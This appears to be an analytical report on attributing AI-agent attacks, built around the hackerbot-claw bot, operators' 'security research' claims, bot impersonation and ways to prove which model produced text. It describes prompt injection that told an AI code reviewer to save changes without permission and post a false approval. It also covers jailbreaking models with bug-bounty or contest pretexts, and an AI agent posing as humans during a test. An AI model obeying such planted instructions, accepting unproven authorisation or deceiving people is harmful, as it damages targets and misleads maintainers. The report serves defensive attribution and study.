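Neither of Anthropic's 2026 publications settles whether hackerbot-claw's claim is true. The bot attacked during the period the September report covers but isn't among the report's hacking cases. Its absence is weak evidence against its claim, since Anthropic picked notable examples and left out most of what it had found. The data on the 832 accounts also covers February and March 2026, but Guru and colleagues anonymised the accounts, so readers can't tell whether the bot's is included.

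### The right model and the wrong person

When a provider finds a match, it learns which account made the request, but someone other than the owner may have been using that account. In August 2026, Anthropic emailed a group of Claude users to tell them that somebody else had been using their accounts. General-purpose malware had copied the login sessions stored on their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (2026). After a person logs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that keeps the person signed in. A thief who presents a copy of that cookie looks to the site like the person who logged in, and doesn't need a password or a second code.

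If one of these thieves had attacked Datadog, Anthropic would correctly find that Claude had written the malicious issue, but the name, email address and payment card on the account would belong to the person whose account was hijacked. One affected user blamed the infection on a pirated game they had downloaded, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*.

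Anthropic was able to tell the thieves from the owners in this campaign. It wrote in its email that its systems had detected the activity, but didn't explain how. It signed out the stolen sessions and refunded the charges. The company could compare locations, devices, working hours or languages, and owners could notice their usage limits draining while they weren't using Claude. But a careful thief could avoid notice by connecting from the owner's country and using little. Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* points out that the theft can also happen again after the sign-out, because malware still on the computer can steal the new cookie from the next login.

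Stolen API keys have the same effect. Anthropic's September report lists "cover" among the things a thief gains, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. GTG-50029 ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so its requests blended in with the owners'. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single victim's key to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic could still describe these attackers, so it must have relied on more than the account details.

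A provider can also wrongly conclude that an account broke its rules. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of every kind and overturned 1,700 of those bans, or about 3%. That figure isn't an error rate, because many people never appeal and the company judges appeals against its own bans.

### Why a provider might speak or stay silent

A provider benefits from announcing that it has caught attackers, because the announcement advertises how powerful its model is and how watchful its staff are. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the GTG-1002 case by accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare governments into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models of its own, so LeCun wasn't a neutral critic. In Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump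 weighs regulations*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins made a milder charge about OpenAI's statement on the Hugging Face attack, calling it a PR announcement first and an apology second.

A provider also has reasons to play down misuse, because customers, regulators and victims may blame it. In September Anthropic stressed that it had found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that thieves had taken keys from its customers, never from Anthropic. Both statements may well be true, but the first depends on how well Anthropic detects such hacking.

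Anthropic's report on its own test agents is the best evidence that the company doesn't simply hide bad news, since most of the victims hadn't noticed and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. But the report followed OpenAI's disclosure and came out while the White House was drafting a voluntary framework for AI companies, so self-interest alone might also explain it.

These incentives make a confirmation from Anthropic more believable than a denial in the hackerbot-claw case. To confirm the bot's claim, Anthropic would have to admit that Claude had helped break into a Datadog project and probably a Microsoft one. Denying it would avoid that embarrassment, and no outsider could refute the denial. Anthropic's silence means little, because it may never have searched for the bot's activity.

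A target could check a provider's confirmation without seeing its logs. Datadog could send Anthropic some of the commands from its private build logs, hold back others that it had never published, and ask what else the session contained. If Anthropic replied with the missing commands and the right times, it must have a record of the session. Datadog could also include an invented command to see whether Anthropic claimed to find it. The test wouldn't work on a denial. Checking a denial would take an independent reviewer with access to the records, like the access METR is due to have for the incidents in Anthropic's own tests.

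## How can a claim to be doing security research be checked?

A thief and a researcher can run the same Claude model in the same harness, so identifying hackerbot-claw's model with certainty would not show whether the bot was doing research. The purpose is the operator's, and no fingerprint of a model's writing or behaviour can reveal it. The operator's messages to the agent are better evidence of purpose, but they can also be false, as they were in the OALABS case.

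An agent's conduct is easier to check than its stated purpose, because targets have logs of what the agent did on their systems, and official texts set out what a researcher may do there.

### The accepted tests

Most of the relevant rules appear in three US government texts. In 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies and supplied a template. These policies tell outsiders which systems they may test and where to report flaws. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers tests that an organisation has commissioned.

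| Test | Where the rule comes from | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | CISA's template treats research that follows the policy as authorised | A published policy or a contract |
| Staying in scope | CISA's template and NIST's guide both call for a list of systems | The list, compared with the systems attacked |
| Least intrusion | CISA lets researchers exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it | The target's logs after the first success |
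| Private reporting | CISA asks for prompt notice and time for a fix before publication | The target's inbox and the date of publication |
| No use of stolen credentials | Follows from CISA's ban on taking data or using a flaw to reach other systems | Records of where and when someone used them |
| A contactable person | NIST's model agreement names the testers and lists contacts | Whether a named person answers |

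The texts differ on two of these tests. CISA accepts anonymous reports from volunteers, so a missing name counts against a bot less than a stolen password does. The Justice Department's definition of good faith doesn't mention permission. It requires researchers to act solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, to work in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. The department adds that people who look for flaws to extort the owners are not acting in good faith, even if they call it research. This policy guides only federal prosecutors, and a target could still sue.

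### hackerbot-claw's record

No investigator reports that any target had invited the bot. A maintainer who accepts pull requests from strangers hasn't agreed to let them run commands with the project's permissions. Without a known policy or contract, the bot also had no agreed scope.

Hackerbot-claw could have reported the flaws privately. Sharma reported the faulty workflows to each affected project through its security channel, and Thierry Abaléa of the company Shipfox checked which ones were still vulnerable and told their maintainers. No investigator mentions a similar report from hackerbot-claw. Such a report would not appear in the account's public activity log, so only the targets could rule it out completely.

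The bot failed the least-intrusion test most clearly at awesome-go. Its first successful run there had already proved the flaw, and a researcher following CISA's template would have stopped and reported it. But the bot came back and took the project's access token, which allowed its holder to change the code and accept pull requests. It did not need the token to show how serious the flaw was, because GitHub already lists a token's permissions in the build log. Cohen could not establish whether anyone used the token before it expired, about an hour after GitHub issued it.

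Most of the bot's other attacks also went further than a demonstration required. They made the target's build machine download and run a script from the attacker's server, when a harmless command that printed a line of text would have proved the same flaw. A maintainer reading the pull request could not tell what the script would do, because the operator could replace it at any time.

The planted instructions at ambient-code are a more mixed case. The first set told the AI reviewer to add an invisible note to the project's front page saying the test had succeeded, a harmless marker that a researcher might choose. But it also told the reviewer to save the change without permission and to post a false approval saying the pull request was ready to merge. CISA's template excludes social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access. The agency wrote that rule with human staff in mind,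 and it is debatable whether it covers an AI reviewer, but a false approval would also have deceived the human maintainers.

The message on Trivy's front page included a claim that the bot had revoked the stolen token, a joke in slang to the maintainers ("You're safe now, king"), and a link to a page describing the exploit. Robert reports that the bot presented itself as a "white hat", a hacker who breaks in only to help, but adds that the hashtag #OperationShutdown doesn't sound benevolent.

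It is unclear whether the bot revoked the token, but the assurance was untrue either way, because the faulty workflow stayed in place until about 1 March and another stranger could still have run code through it. The bot also used a stolen credential to publish its method before Aqua fixed the flaw. A bot that wanted to warn Aqua could have sent the same information privately.

The bot's request for cryptocurrency donations is weak evidence of its purpose. Many legitimate projects ask for money, and Robert's article about the attack ends with an appeal for donations. The Justice Department is concerned about extortion, and no investigator reports that the bot demanded payment in return for silence or a stolen token.

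Neither the wallet addresses nor the bot's other contact details identified anyone. The domain's registration gave only a country, Saint Kitts and Nevis. The bot's commits gave the email address "hackerbot@claw", which has no working domain and so couldn't receive replies, but its malicious commit at Akri used a real contributor's email address. Cohen thinks the attacker's script probably copied this from the build machine's settings, so it may not have been a deliberate disguise.

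These findings don't depend on who caused the worst damage at Trivy, because taking the awesome-go token is enough to fail the test on least intrusion. Cohen believes the bot's operator also deleted the releases and published the malicious VS Code extension, which would make the research claim untenable. But ramimac attributes the original token theft to another account, so the deletions and the extension can't safely be counted against hackerbot-claw.

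### The case for the other side

Legitimate researchers often work without asking permission. BoostSecurity continuously scans public repositories, and on 29 November 2025 its scanner flagged the flaw in Trivy's workflow, three months before the attacks. It didn't need to break in, because the workflow file was public. But neither of the company's two articles on the attacks mentions warning Aqua at the time. If it gave no warning, BoostSecurity would pass the test for least intrusion but fail the one for prompt reporting, though nobody would call it a criminal for that.

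Parts of hackerbot-claw's behaviour also fit a researcher with poor judgement. The bot signed its attacks, published a log of its successes and left a harmless commit at Datadog, and ramimac describes it as "an automated penetration testing bot". Revoking Trivy's token could have helped, since according to the maintainers' timeline a thief had begun using it the previous day. A thief who wanted to keep secret access would have had no reason to deface the front page, but someone seeking fame or donations, or trying to embarrass Aqua, would have.

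Attackers and legitimate testers can leave similar traces. According to BoostSecurity, three GitHub accounts tried to exploit the same test repository, owned by the software company New Relic, on 27 January 2026. The repository appears to have been a training exercise with deliberate flaws. One account, MegaGame10418, attacked Trivy a month later. Another, bhtestaccount123, seems to belong to an ordinary tester and was still active when BoostSecurity published its findings. Someone who saw only that day's attempts could easily have taken all three for students, or for criminals.

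The depth of an intrusion doesn't show whether it was research either. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, reports that Hacktron AI used Claude to help exploit flaws at OpenAI, take over employee accounts and reach an internal code repository. That is further than hackerbot-claw is known to have got at Datadog or Microsoft. But Hacktron was a named company, and OpenAI paid it through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The payment shows that OpenAI accepted the report, which is better evidence than any claim Hacktron could make about itself, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had approved every step beforehand.

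Real research can also do serious harm, as it did when agents broke into real systems during Anthropic's and AISI's tests. A bot's conduct therefore shows whether it had permission and what damage it did, but gives much less evidence of why its operator sent it. On the published evidence, hackerbot-claw acted without permission, took at least one token and altered Trivy's front page. Its operator could still have been a thief, a publicity seeker or a hobbyist who thought the break-ins were helpful.

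Evidence of what happened afterwards would help distinguish these explanations. A private report to a target, dated before the first public accounts, would support the hobbyist explanation. Signs that the operator had sold or reused a stolen token would support theft. The operator's instructions to the agent could also help if investigators compared them with what the operator did with the results.

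### Whom the word "research" is meant for

Hackerbot-claw's public profile describes its activity as "security research." Operators also have a reason to describe their work this way to their own AI, because models are more willing to help with testing than with crime.

Cisco Talos studied prompt histories that hackers had left exposed and found that operators often told the model their attacks were authorised. They said that they owned the target, or that the task was part of a bug bounty or hacking contest, and the model often accepted this without proof. One Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly called the work a contest, but the targets included live surveillance cameras. The model had no way to contact the cameras' owners, who could have disproved the claim at once.

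Not every such description was a pretext. In one workspace, the operator had listed which systems a private bug bounty programme allowed testers to attack and which it excluded, and had told the model to test only what it could reach without logging in. The agent kept evidence for more than 40 findings and drafted a report for each. Talos judged that the operator was probably a legitimate researcher. The draft reports support that judgment, as does the list of excluded systems, which would be of little use to someone who only wanted the model's cooperation.

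The evidence about another operator, who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese, was mixed. This person kept test spreadsheets, worked on a staging system (a copy of an application for testing) and supplied a report in the name of a security company. But they also acknowledged that one server didn't belong to the client's application, then had the AI try passwords against it. That breaks the scope rule even if the rest of the job was genuine. Talos says it often could not tell whether an operator was working for a client or using the story to get past the model's safeguards.

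Models sometimes asked for proof, such as a link to a bug bounty programme or a written scope, but in other cases they complied when the operator merely repeated the claim. A genuine link would prove little by itself. A model can check whether a public policy covers the target, but an operator can send the link without having read the policy or intending to follow it.

The description given to the AI can also reach the victim. *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes attacks from ten internet addresses whose requests carried contest or research labels. The labels appeared in user agent strings, passwords, access key names and the name of a session on Amazon's cloud. Clark infers that operators had described the work this way to their models, which then copied the wording into the tools they wrote. Sysdig did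 not see the prompts, but the choice of fields supports this inference, since the session name appears only in the victim's audit log and an attacker gains nothing by labelling it.

Clark's other inference is weaker. Two addresses, which Sysdig tracks as separate operators, sent the same long label to the same kind of target and later shared several more labels. Clark thinks the most likely explanation is that both operators had given their models similar descriptions. But models vary their wording, so a shared tool would explain repeated exact matches at least as well.

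The labels did not change how Sysdig's own systems classified the traffic, though Clark warns that they misled AI tools used to analyse it. Sysdig now treats a user agent that names a specific catalogued flaw as a reason for an analyst to look closer. That is sensible, but the label is better evidence of AI-written code than of bad intent, because a bug hunter who worked within the rules and described the job honestly to the same model could leave the same label.

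Clark also reports that an attacker sent a victim's AI agent a malicious request worded as a security check by the repository's owner. Hackerbot-claw's claim to be doing research could instead have been meant for the public, for its own model, or for both.

A claim to be doing security research is weak evidence that a bot's operator is a researcher, because the claim can also help other operators get an AI to cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine researchers run 20% of the bots that break into projects uninvited, and that 90% of their bots and 60% of the others claim to be doing research. Of 100 such bots, 18 run by researchers and 48 run by others would make the claim. The claim would therefore raise the chance that the operator is a researcher from 20% to only about 27%.

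### Two emails from a self-described Claude

On 2 September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The writer of the first signed as Tenner and claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". Tenner's task was to turn $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet into $10 within 24 hours, under rules that included never claiming to be human to anyone who sincerely asked. The email listed the barriers that had stopped Tenner on websites and linked to a full record that included Tenner's errors.

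The writer of the second email also claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. It had surveyed the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 477 sites that responded, 257 required an application, and eight of those had added instructions to the form to catch bots.

Schneier could have checked many of the details, but few of the checks would have shown who or what had written to him.

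| Statement | How a recipient could check it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tenner sent the email from its own mail server | Look up the sending server in the email's technical headers | Who set up the server |
| The wallet began with $4.75 | Read its public transaction history, if the linked record gives the address | Who controls the wallet |
| The site lemmy.world deleted Tenner's post because the account was too new | Look in the site's moderation log | Whether an AI wrote the post |
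| Eight of 257 application forms contain instructions for bots | Repeat the survey with the published tool | Whether an agent did the survey unaided |
| The writer of the first email is Claude | Nothing in the email would help | Which model, if any, wrote it |
| Both agents act autonomously | Nothing in the emails would help | How much a person directed them |

The survey's arithmetic is also correct, since eight out of 257 is 3.1%, as the email states. The writer stresses that 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users belong to a site with such an instruction. A recipient could notice that 58,455 of those users, or 87%, belong to one site, lemmy.ml. The writer's claim to have found the first documented defensive use of invisible text is much harder to check, because a single earlier example would refute it.

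When a reader suggested that people sometimes pretend their odd behaviour is the work of an autonomous LLM, Schneier replied "Possibly", and added that both emails read like AI writing. Their style is some evidence that a model drafted the text, but not that an agent sent it.

The second writer's conduct was better than hackerbot-claw's. The forms were public, others can check the method and data, and the writer withheld the name of the site with the invisible instruction because naming it would have made the trap useless. The writer also claims not to have applied to any of the sites, which a recipient could not confirm. The emails offered a way to reply but named no responsible person. In Tenner's case this may have been deliberate, because one of its rules was not to borrow its operator's identity. Tenner also complained that websites had refused it in the same way whether or not it said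 it was an AI, and that a bot that wants a label has nowhere to get one.

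## Can an honest bot prove who it is?

An honest bot gains little from giving its name, because other programs on the web can use the same name. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors automated internet scanning, recorded 824 IP addresses sending requests under the names of six AI crawlers run by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Each company publishes the addresses its real crawlers use, and none of the 824 was on any of the lists.

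The impostors requested files where websites keep database passwords and cloud access keys. GreyNoise saw only the requests, so it doesn't know whether any site returned a file. The requests probably came from one tool working through a list of names, because all six names came from the same addresses in almost equal volume, and the software behind them had used more than 1,500 names in 90 days. One of the six, Google-Extended, isn't the name of any crawler. Website owners write it in robots.txt, the file that states a site's rules for bots, to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. All 263,849 sessions under that name were therefore forged.

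A site owner who read only the names could have accused Anthropic of trying to steal passwords. Over the same weeks, Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more often than any other file and never asked for credentials. None of the requests under the six forged names were for robots.txt.

In November 2025, Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* warned that criminals were building bots to impersonate AI agents. The security company was most worried about agents that shop or book travel. Websites used to let trusted bots read pages but not submit forms, and they must relax that rule for agents to buy things. An impostor that passes as a trusted agent can then submit forms too, for example to try stolen passwords on a login page.

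### Checking more than the name

A visiting program writes its own user agent string, so the impostors could copy Anthropic's ClaudeBot string exactly, and no rule based on the name could separate them from the real ClaudeBot. Fayolle and colleagues call blocking by user agent "trivially bypassed" for the same reason.

A website can identify a bot more reliably by checking the address its request came from against the list of addresses that the company it names publishes. A bot can claim any name, but it needs a working address to receive the reply, so it can't easily use one of Anthropic's. The site has to check the list for the specific crawler named, because some companies, such as OpenAI, publish separate lists for different crawlers. The lists change, and an out-of-date copy can make a genuine crawler look like an impostor. Radware rated Anthropic's crawler among the easiest to impersonate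 because the company published no addresses. Anthropic now publishes a list, which GreyNoise used in its comparison.

Address lists are weaker when a company rents its servers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that the cloud platform owns the address and little ties that address to the company renting the server. A list may therefore include an address that another customer now uses.

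A two-way domain lookup relies on live records instead of a list. The website first looks up the visitor's address in the internet's naming system to find its domain name. Whoever controls the address also controls that record, so an attacker could make it show a Google name. The website then looks up the name and checks that it leads back to the same address. Only Google can set that second record, so the forgery fails. Google can also remove the second record as soon as it stops using the address.

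Both checks identify a network, which many people may be using. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a listed address shows that traffic came from a network OpenAI operates but doesn't identify the user. Some agents can't pass either check. According to DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had no identifiable addresses or domain records when the agent launched, and websites had to recognise it by a cryptographic signature.

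### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, the method OpenAI's agent used, relies on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Meunier and Major's draft describes the following steps.

1. The bot's owner creates the two keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a key directory, usually a file at a fixed place on the owner's domain.
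2. The bot prepares a request and chooses which parts to sign. These must include the website's name and the address of the key directory.
3. The bot adds the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier calculated from the public key.
4. The bot signs all of this with the private key. It sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the directory's address.
5. The website fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the identifier.
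6. The website rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed a signed part, or the signature has expired, the check fails.

The directory's address is unverified until step 5, because a bot can give any address. An impostor could name OpenAI's directory, but the website would find only OpenAI's public keys there, and the impostor's signature would not match any of them.

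In August 2025, Willison captured a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. Its user agent string described an ordinary Chrome browser, but the signature information named chatgpt.com. The signature covered the site's name, the page and the type of request, and was valid for one hour.

Someone who intercepts a signed request can resend it until the signature expires. If the signature covers only the site's name and the directory's address, the interceptor can also reuse it for other pages on that site. The draft therefore recommends that signatures last at most 24 hours and encourages bots to sign more of the request.

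### Adoption in 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a standard. The version by Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, is dated 1 September 2026. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted it as a draft.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says the browser signs its requests as chatgpt.com. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its agents' requests by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the websites they serve. Lumar, which sells website analysis, still calls the method niche on the open web.

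Google is more cautious. It introduced the Google-Agent name in March 2026 and published its signing instructions in May. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says Google signs only some of the agent's requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses, domain records and user agents. An unsigned request that names Google-Agent may therefore be genuine.

### What a valid signature leaves open

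A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed the request. According to the draft, the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. Hackerbot-claw's owner had a domain before the attacks began and could have truthfully signed every request under it. Signatures would have let websites link the bot's visits, but they would not have shown that it ran on Claude. They would also have been of little use to Datadog, because the bot's requests went to GitHub, and only GitHub could have checked the signatures.

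A signature can cover a statement of purpose, but the signature only shows who made the statement. A companion draft from the IETF (2026) lets a bot publish a card with its name, a contact address and its expected user agent. A working contact address would help a target reach whoever is responsible, which hackerbot-claw's email address did not.

Even a well-known bot's purpose can be unclear. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than a third of the crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that combine several uses, such as search and AI training. A site can know that a visitor is Google's crawler and still not know what Google will do with the page. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in this complaint.

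A signature also doesn't show that an AI is acting, because an ordinary script can sign with the same key. Xu and Li (2026) propose a separate test for this in *Proof-of-Agentness*. Their program fills a story template with random names and facts, generates a question about the story and calculates the right answer itself. The visitor has to read the story to answer. Eight LLMs were right 96.5% of the time, using 1,647 tokens on average. A correct answer is good evidence that an LLM helped answer the question, but a script could pass the question to a model and do everything else itself. The test also doesn't identify the model.

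The most serious gap is that an attacker can work through somebody else's honest bot. DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026) describes four cases.

| Genuine service | Target | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's browsing agent | Electronics shop | Requested a page with hidden code in the address |
| Meta's crawler | Tourism website | Tested a guestbook for a similar weakness |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | Financial news site | Sent a command meant for the site's database |
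| Comet, Perplexity's browser | Financial services login page | Tried to sign up again and again, every six to eight seconds |

In the first three cases, the requests came from the companies' own networks, so the address check correctly identified the sender. DataDome thinks the attackers gave the services malicious links, for example by asking Perplexity to summarise a page. Nobody outside the companies can confirm this, and a crawler such as GPTBot could also have followed a malicious link it found on a web page. Either way, the named company ran the bot but had no part in the attack.

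A signature would not have helped, because the services would have signed the malicious requests along with all the others. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks that agent as one that end users can control, so a website can at least tell that the company that signed a request may not have chosen to make it. The website would need the company's records to find the person who did.

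### Proving which model wrote the text

These checks all identify the sender, but to prove that it is "powered by claude-opus-4-5", a bot would need evidence from whoever ran the model. There are three main ways to produce that evidence.

The simplest method is a signed receipt. Anthropic could sign a short statement with each answer, giving the model's name, the time and a hash of the text. An operator could publish the receipt beside a pull request, and anyone could check it against Anthropic's public key. A reseller that swapped in another model could not forge the receipt. Signing would add little overhead, because a modern signature takes up 64 bytes and a computer can produce thousands per second.

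The receipt is hard to link to what the bot did. A person who attacked by hand could publish a valid receipt for a commit message from an ordinary chat, and someone else could copy both the text and the receipt. The target could prevent copying by supplying a fresh random number for the model to include in its answer, but then the target would have to take part. Any edit, even a corrected typo, would also break the match with the hash.

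Anthropic already has something similar for its own use. When Claude uses extended thinking, the setting named in hackerbot-claw's profile, Anthropic's service returns a signature with the reasoning. The harness sends both back in later requests, and Anthropic can then check that Claude wrote the reasoning. The feature protects conversations with that service and was not designed for outsiders to check.

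Hardware attestation lets a verifier rely on a chip instead of the provider's word. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software the server loads and signs that hash together with a random number from the verifier. If the software also hashes the model's parameters before loading them, the verifier can compare both hashes with the expected ones.

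This works best for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and compute the hash. For Claude, outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's statement that a given hash belongs to Opus 4.5. Attestation could also cover the harness and its system prompt, so it is the only one of the three that could readily provide evidence of an agent's standing instructions. An operator could still have a bad purpose that the instructions don't mention.

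Cloud services already sell attestation, and it slows servers only slightly. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode slowed typical LLM requests by less than 7%. The main weakness of attestation is that someone with physical access to the server may be able to forge it. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.Fail, an attack that reads secrets from a server's memory using equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines and showed that forged attestations could also undermine Nvidia's protections. Attestation is therefore better evidence when a large cloud company runs the server than when a reseller or an attacker has physical control of it.

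The third method, a zero-knowledge proof of computation, requires no trust in the provider or the chip. Whoever runs the model publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the parameters without revealing them. They then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those parameters, applied to this input, produced this output. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. zkLLM, published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. zkGPT, published in 2025, took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller 2019 model. If the time grew in proportion to size, zkLLM would need about 19 hours for a model with a trillion parameters. Outsiders would also need some reason to believe that the commitment belongs to the model named.

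Checking by repeating the work takes less computation. With TOPLOC, a 2025 method, the server stores 258 bytes of its internal results for every 32 tokens it produces. An auditor with the same parameters runs the text through the model again and compares the results. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every substituted model. But the auditor needs the parameters, so only Anthropic or someone it trusted could check Claude this way.

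| Proof | Whom the checker must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider | One signature per answer | Standard technique, but needs providers to adopt it |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the server | Under 7% slower in the 2024 benchmark | On sale, with known physical attacks |
| Proof of computation | Whoever links the commitment to the model's name | Minutes per run for mid-sized models in 2024 | Research |
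| Repeating the work | An auditor who has the parameters | Another run of the model | Tested on open-weight models |

### When a missing proof starts to matter

All of these proofs need the operator's cooperation, and a malicious operator has good reasons to refuse. A signature gives websites a stable name to block and lets investigators link attacks. A receipt would lead investigators to an account that the provider could close. An attacker who wants credibility can get it more easily by sending requests through a genuine agent, as in DataDome's cases. An operator who wanted fame might be tempted to offer proof. Hackerbot-claw's operator did publish a log of its successes, but proving which model it used would have pointed Anthropic to the account.

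Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature. This is nearly true while few bots sign, but becomes less true as more do. Suppose 10% of the bots visiting a site are malicious and none of these sign. The table shows the chance that an unsigned bot is malicious, depending on how many honest bots sign.

| Honest bots that sign | Unsigned bots that are malicious |
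|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

A missing signature is weak evidence that a bot is dishonest until nearly every honest bot signs. That is a long way off if DataDome is right that 80% of AI agents don't declare themselves properly when they visit websites. DataDome sells protection against such visitors and doesn't explain what "properly" means. The table also applies only to visitors that a site already knows are bots, because people's browsers don't sign requests.

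Some honest operators will also have reasons not to sign, such as privacy. Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe an alternative in *Building an open Agentic Internet*. A site that knows a person issues an anonymous token, which the person's agent can show to other sites. The token makes the agent easier to trust without revealing its name. If such tokens become common, a missing signature will be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

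A website can learn much more from a missing proof when the visitor claims to be a particular company's bot, because then only how often that company's bots supply the proof matters. If Anthropic always sends its crawler from its published addresses, a visitor claiming to be ClaudeBot from any other address is an impostor, even if no other company publishes a list. Signatures could work the same way for a company that signs every request.

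The same reasoning applies to model names. In February 2026, hackerbot-claw had no standard way to prove that it ran on Claude, so the lack of proof doesn't count against its claim. If Anthropic began offering receipts and most honest operators published them, a bot that claimed to run on Claude without a receipt would deserve more suspicion.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers are those who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. If the system generates text, images, sound or video, they must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect, though older systems received extra time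 to comply.

Those who use AI systems professionally ("deployers" in the Act) have narrower duties, such as disclosing deepfakes and some AI-written text published to inform the public. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules but not from Article 50, so the developers of an open-source agent may have to comply.

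Article 50 does not require a bot to name its model, operator or purpose to the people it deals with. Hackerbot-claw's profile, which called it an AI agent, would probably have satisfied the first duty, though its attacks ended five months before the duty applied. The AISI agent that posed as two human developers came closer to what the rule is meant to prevent, but it did so during a test in Britain in late July 2026, a few days before the duty applied.

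A criminal who breaks into computers is unlikely to worry about a labelling rule. The rule may still help investigators indirectly. If most lawful agents announce that they are AIs, an agent that pretends to be a person will look more suspicious once someone discovers it is an AI. The rule won't help investigators check a model name, because lawful agents can leave that out.
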